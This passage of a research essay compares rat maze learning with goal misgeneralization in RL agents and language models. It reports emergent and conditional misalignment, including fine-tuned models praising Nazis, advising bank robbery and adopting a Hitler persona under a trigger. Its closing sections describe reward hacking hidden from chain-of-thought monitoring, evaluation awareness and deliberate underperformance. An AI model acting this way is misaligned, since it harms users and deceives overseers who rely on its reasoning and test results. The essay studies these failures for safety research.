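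In another test, the researchers blocked a familiar route and let the agent discover the barrier only from the square next to it. When they returned the agent to the start, it still headed for the barrier, because its predictions for the earlier squares had not changed. It could use a new reward at once but not a new layout. Versions that recalculated their predictions, or updated them by replaying past experience, reduced this problem. Animals may share some of this limitation. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* reports that in a maze with frequently changing barriers, rats and humans moved more like successor-representation agents than like the other RL agents tested.

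The predictions also depend on how the agent explored. Menezes and colleagues simulated a 14-unit maze like Tolman and Honzik's, with 50 unrewarded runs followed by 50 rewarded ones. Agents learned fastest in the rewarded runs if their earlier runs had ended where the reward was later placed. Agents that had explored until time ran out learned more slowly, and agents that had not explored were slowest. Karn and Munn's rats followed the same pattern. An agent whose exploration always ends in one place learns predictions that favour going there, so even what it learns without reward can suit some goals better than others.

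### Giving an agent its goal after training

Behavioural foundation models extend this idea to larger problems. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such a model as an agent that trains without rewards in a fixed environment and can then act on many different reward functions without further learning. The policy takes an extra input z, a list of numbers that represents the goal. The agent describes each state by a list of features φ(s) and approximates the reward there as

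r(s) ≈ φ(s) · z

A user sets a goal by supplying examples of states with their rewards, and a program finds the z that fits them best without changing the network's weights. According to *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), these agents have performed nearly optimally on many new tasks involving movement or reaching a target, though in those experiments they could observe everything relevant about their state.

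AI agents do not easily transfer what they learned to new surroundings. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a grid where each cell had its own reward. Agents trained in one layout adapted to new rewards over six attempts, but performance collapsed when agents were trained in several layouts. These agents had no way to tell which layout they were in, and they did much better once the researchers added a component that estimated it.

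The user must also be able to specify the goal. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that if the reward comes from a user's reactions, nobody can list the rewards in advance, so the agent has to explore to discover them. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that even with a list, the standard method of inferring the goal may misjudge the few states with high rewards, because it reduces the error across all states. The agent then behaves worse, although its knowledge of the environment is unchanged.

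A calculation shows how such an agent could acquire a proxy goal. Suppose φ has two features, one for being at the cheese and one for being in the corner. In every rewarded example, the cheese is in the corner and the reward is 1. Any z whose entries add up to 1 then fits perfectly, and the smallest is (0.5, 0.5). In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent would value the corner as much as the cheese. Adding one example with a reward of 1 for cheese away from the corner changes z to (1, 0), which corrects the goal without retraining the agent.

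### Easier to redirect, and better at the wrong goal

Experiments have shown that broad knowledge makes an agent easier to redirect. Successor-representation agents took the shortest route to a new reward on their first attempt, and behavioural foundation models adapted to new rewards in a familiar environment. Retrieval helped Lampinen and colleagues' agents reach objects that had never been targets. Mini and colleagues' edits to their maze network often failed to send the mouse to places far from its usual route. This fits the pattern if the mouse had little usable knowledge of those places, but the edits may have failed for other reasons.

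We can infer that broad knowledge also makes an agent better at pursuing an unintended goal, although none of these experiments gave the agents a wrong goal on purpose. The inference follows fairly directly from how the agents work, because a policy that can reach any location for a suitable z will also reach the wrong location for a mistaken z. An agent that knows only the route to the cheese would be more likely to get lost if it came to pursue something else. Broader knowledge could therefore turn what Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability into a failure of goal.

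Researchers could test this by training one agent to explore a whole maze and another to explore only part of it, then giving both the same ambiguous examples of cheese in the corner. They could move the corner's landmarks to an area that only the first agent had explored, to see how much its extra knowledge helped it pursue the proxy. They could then add examples of cheese elsewhere and count how many each agent needed before it went to the cheese.

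## Do the same training variables shape the goals of language models?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, usually a user's message followed by the reply they want, and often use RL after that. Each fine-tuning example can fit more than one rule, just as a run from the north of a plus-maze fits both "go west" and "turn right". If every example contains code with a security flaw, the model might learn to write flawed code, or it might learn to harm users.

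### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues ran this experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

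They also trained control models on secure code, and others on the same insecure code but with users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither kind became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone does not explain the effect. The user's request matters because a helpful assistant would write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, while only a careless or malicious one would give it without warning to a user who hadn't.

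The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions, with correct and incorrect answers, in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect answers in any field became broadly misaligned, while copies fine-tuned on correct answers did not. When the researchers asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

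Wang and colleagues got a similar result with RL by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, without the many words in a written example that might hint at a bad character. The tendency to generalise so broadly therefore probably came more from the model than from details of the training signal.

A stranger case comes from a study of what Betley's group called "weird generalization". *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data as 90 personal questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, plus 3,000 ordinary examples. Many of the 90 answers are harmless, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions also asked for the reply in an unusual format. After this training, GPT-4.1 normally behaved like ChatGPT. When a question asked for the unusual format, it called itself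 Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. The model had apparently learned what the 90 answers had in common, not just the separate facts.

### A character as a cue

To investigate why a model would pick up the character behind the examples and not just the task, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a tool that breaks activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

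Nadaf found a similar structure in a smaller model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model process the same reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. When he removed the resulting component throughout fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. Adding the component to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

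This is fairly strong evidence that the model's existing representation of a harmful character produces the broad effect. However, removing the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training examples, so removal is not a cure.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining these results by treating models like people, and recommends studying how the training data relate to what the model already represents. Hull gave similar advice when he suggested thinking of a rat as a robot. But explanations that use "personas" are compatible with this approach if a persona is just a pattern of activations that researchers can measure and remove. A persona is then a highly salient cue, much like the windows and cages that rats used to find their way around a room.

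The spread is also fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often five models adopted a trained persona on the subject they were trained on and on other subjects. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the results for different models and training settings fell close to the same line. The persona generally spread less when the researchers changed only the deeper layers of the network.

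### Variety and the order of training

Varying the cheese's position in the mazes weakened the corner as a proxy, because the corner no longer predicted the reward as well. In language models, more variety can make misgeneralization worse. Nadaf kept the amount of bad data constant but spread it over four subjects, and the model became more broadly misaligned than the variety alone could explain. Variety favours whatever rule still fits all the examples, and "give harmful advice" fits all four subjects, while "give bad medical advice" fits only one.

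Adding good examples should help, because a model that is always harmful would then get some of its training examples wrong. But these distinguishing cases only count against being harmful everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. They then asked the model the standard questions with and without a reference to the sea or fishing. They also tested other common remedies, adding a different cue from the training data each time.

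| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions about the sea or fishing |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when asked to answer as a piece of Python code |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat examples | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% when asked to answer as a piece of Python code |
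| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentions teaching |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. All these models look safe on the standard questions. The good examples taught them where to behave well, but they still behaved harmfully in contexts that resembled the bad examples. Whyte's rats may have done something similar if they learned a separate turn for each starting view. A probe that leaves out the cue therefore can't show whether a remedy has removed a behaviour or only limited it to contexts where the cue is present.

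The figures in the table also suggest that the order of training matters. The model trained in two stages saw about 6,000 examples of insecure code and then 10,000 of chat, so about 38% of its examples were insecure. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data, the misalignment rate with the Python cue was 22.3% when 20% of the examples were insecure code and 25.0% when 90% were. Training on chat afterwards reduced it to 0.41%, although the total amounts of data may have differed. Training on good examples last therefore seems to work much better than mixing them in, but the model keeps a little of what it learned earlier, as Brown and Young's agents did.

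Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 good examples fully suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code. Their test questions did not include the Python cue, so their result does not conflict with the later one.

An early stage of training can also affect how widely a later lesson spreads. Developers often put an instruction, called a system prompt, before a conversation. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned first on one task without a system prompt and then on another task with one. The first stage made the second lesson spread more widely beyond the prompt used to teach it. It had also brought the model's internal representation of its prompted character closer to that of its default character. A developer who tests each stage separately could miss this effect, because the first stage may look harmless until the second follows.

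### Telling the model what is wanted

In 1948 Tolman pointed out that a person in an experiment knows the instructions beforehand, while a rat has to discover them. When a rat learns to choose between a black door and a white one, much of what it learns is that the colour matters and the side doesn't. Tolman made an exception for mazes, where he thought rats naturally expect the same path to lead to the same result. Even there, an experimenter can't tell a rat which result they want or why. Researchers can give language models explanations during training, so they can change the explanation while keeping the behaviour in the examples the same.

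Requesting the insecure code as teaching material prevented misalignment on the standard questions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a method that uses a fixed instruction instead. Developers add a prompt that calls for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model, which then shows less of the behaviour. The proposed explanation is that the prompt already produces much of the behaviour, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

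This closely resembles blocking. Suppose the full strength in the Rescorla-Wagner rule is 10 and a prompt supplies 8 at the start, leaving 2 to be learned. If the prompt and the rest of the context are equally salient, each gains 1, so the rest of the context ends at 1. It would have reached 10 if training had not included the prompt. The rule also implies that a prompt which elicits more of the behaviour before training should leave the model with less of it after training, when the prompt is removed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, reports that pattern and recommends using it to choose prompts before training.

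Blocking also suggests a risk, because the first cue continues to control behavior. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with a training prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without the prompt but did so nearly 100% of the time with it, compared with 31% for models trained without it. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" made them call themselves Hitler in many cases. Results varied greatly between random seeds, and a different training prompt left a much narrower trigger.

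The prompt's effect is weaker when a model learns from its own replies, which is closer to how RL works. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. With that prompt in place, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the standard questions after training on its own false answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Harmless and opposite versions of the prompt had no effect on the model trained on its own answers.

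*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to do the same thing earlier in training, with a made-up marker instead of an ordinary prompt. When the researchers trained models on two tasks at once, ordinary inoculation prompts worked better than the marker. Some of the misalignment also became tied to the format of the task, and adding instructions to the test questions brought it back.

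### Can an explanation settle an ambiguous task?

These prompts all excuse bad behaviour, but developers would also like to explain good behaviour, so that the model applies the reason in situations the training examples don't cover. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested this with, in effect, a dual-solution task. A model had to choose one of five ships for a trading run, either by following a charter of seven rules or by picking the cheapest ship to maximise profit. In the ambiguous training examples, both motives led to the same ship.

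Before this fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models on synthetic documents about dispatchers, a stage called midtraining. Some models read about dispatchers who followed the charter, and others about dispatchers who maximised profit. The documents contained 190 million tokens (words and word fragments). The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same 8,192 ambiguous examples. In test cases where the two motives led to different choices, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit models chose profit 92% of the time. The explanation in the documents determined which rule the models learned from identical examples, whereas experimenters can't use an explanation to change what a rat learns.

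The effect was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. Charter choices then fell from 90% to 13% in the charter models, and profit choices fell from 92% to 46% in the profit models. A few distinguishing cases can therefore have a large effect, as they did in CoinRun, but they move the model towards whatever they reward. A few mistaken examples in a developer's training data may influence the model more than a long explanation does.

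Charter choices also fell more than profit choices did. One possible reason is that finding the lowest price is easier than applying seven rules, so it takes little to make a model settle on it. The RL results are consistent with this. In models that did not write out their reasoning, the charter documents raised charter choices by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning but only 8% after RL, although the RL tasks were just as ambiguous. After RL, all these models chose profit slightly more than half the time.

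Explanations were also a weak substitute for examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of these two rules from the midtraining documents and left only descriptions. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones their study copied.

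### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

The charter models whose behaviour had changed still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as those that followed it. In the RL experiments, models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway. Packard and McGaugh's rats likewise still knew where the food was after the turning habit had come to control their behaviour. A model's answers about its rules may therefore not predict its behaviour, even when they show that it has learned the rules.

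The opposite can also happen, when a model keeps doing something but stops mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without properly doing the task) to a model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

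If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Open hacks fell slightly, from about 89 to 80, so someone who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking, but silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46.

The penalty had created another ambiguous task, because a model could avoid it either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely caused the change. The experiment was small and not part of any production model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

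Blodgett's rats had learned more than their errors showed, and Google's model still took shortcuts after its reasoning stopped showing them. The causes differ, because the rats had no reward for running well, while the model was rewarded for hiding its shortcuts. A closer parallel to the model would be a psychologist penalising rats for hesitating at junctions. The rats might stop hesitating, but the psychologist wouldn't know whether they had become any surer of the way.

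Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company.

Reasoning can become misleading even without a penalty for mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce an Anthropic experiment with publicly available models. In some runs, the researchers added a common penalty for drifting far from the model's original behaviour. The models in these runs learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the task honestly. Honest-sounding reasoning was presumably closer to how the original model wrote, so the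 penalty favoured it.

The same work gives reason to doubt that emergent misalignment is inevitable. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that in Anthropic's earlier experiments, models that learned to hack also became strongly misaligned on every test, including tests for sabotage. The paper's reproduction also produced consistent hacking, but broad misalignment appeared only on some tests and in some runs.

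### What limits the comparison with rats

Pretraining is the largest difference between language models and animals in mazes. A laboratory rat has its senses, its instincts and perhaps experience of a few earlier mazes, whereas a language model has already learned from countless descriptions of people, including villains. Training on ninety facts can make a model adopt Hitler's persona only because its pretraining included a great deal about him. No series of training trials could have a similar effect on a rat, or on a maze agent that starts with random weights.

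Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of these characters. They searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that control misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and replies did. Models seem to learn about the character from the stories, and to learn to act as that character from examples in the form of a conversation.

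In this respect, pretraining is like the first stage of Brown and Young's experiments, but nobody can pretrain a large model many times, leaving out different characters each time.

Results also depend on the size and type of model. Midtraining had no effect on the choices of the smallest model that Baines and colleagues tried, whatever the dose. In Nadaf's model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the same code requested for teaching did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so stating the teaching purpose gave no protection. The teaching cue brought out misalignment in 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers but only 0.3% of GPT-4o's. Rats in different laboratories also gave conflicting results, but psychologists could keep testing the same species, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

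Most of these tests also measure what a model writes in reply to a question. A model that suggests robbing a bank is not competently pursuing a robbery, so its answer alone is not goal misgeneralization. The ship experiment comes closer to testing for it, because the model had to make choices and the researchers could vary what those choices cost. After ambiguous fine-tuning, charter models kept following the charter even as it became more expensive. After fine-tuning with the 2% of conflicting examples, they followed it much less often as the price rose.

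Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. A rat on a probe trial can notice that the food is missing, but it doesn't know that anyone is studying its choices. Google takes this possibility seriously enough that its report on Gemini 4 Argon covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

If a reference to fishing can change how a model behaves, as in conditional misalignment, then signs of a test might change it too. Every test that contains those signs would then give the same reassuring result, so running more of them would not help. Researchers can check the model's written reasoning for suspicion that it is being tested, but Google's training run suggests that a model can stop mentioning something and still act on it. They would need tests that the model can't tell apart from ordinary use, or ways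 to detect suspicion in its activations.
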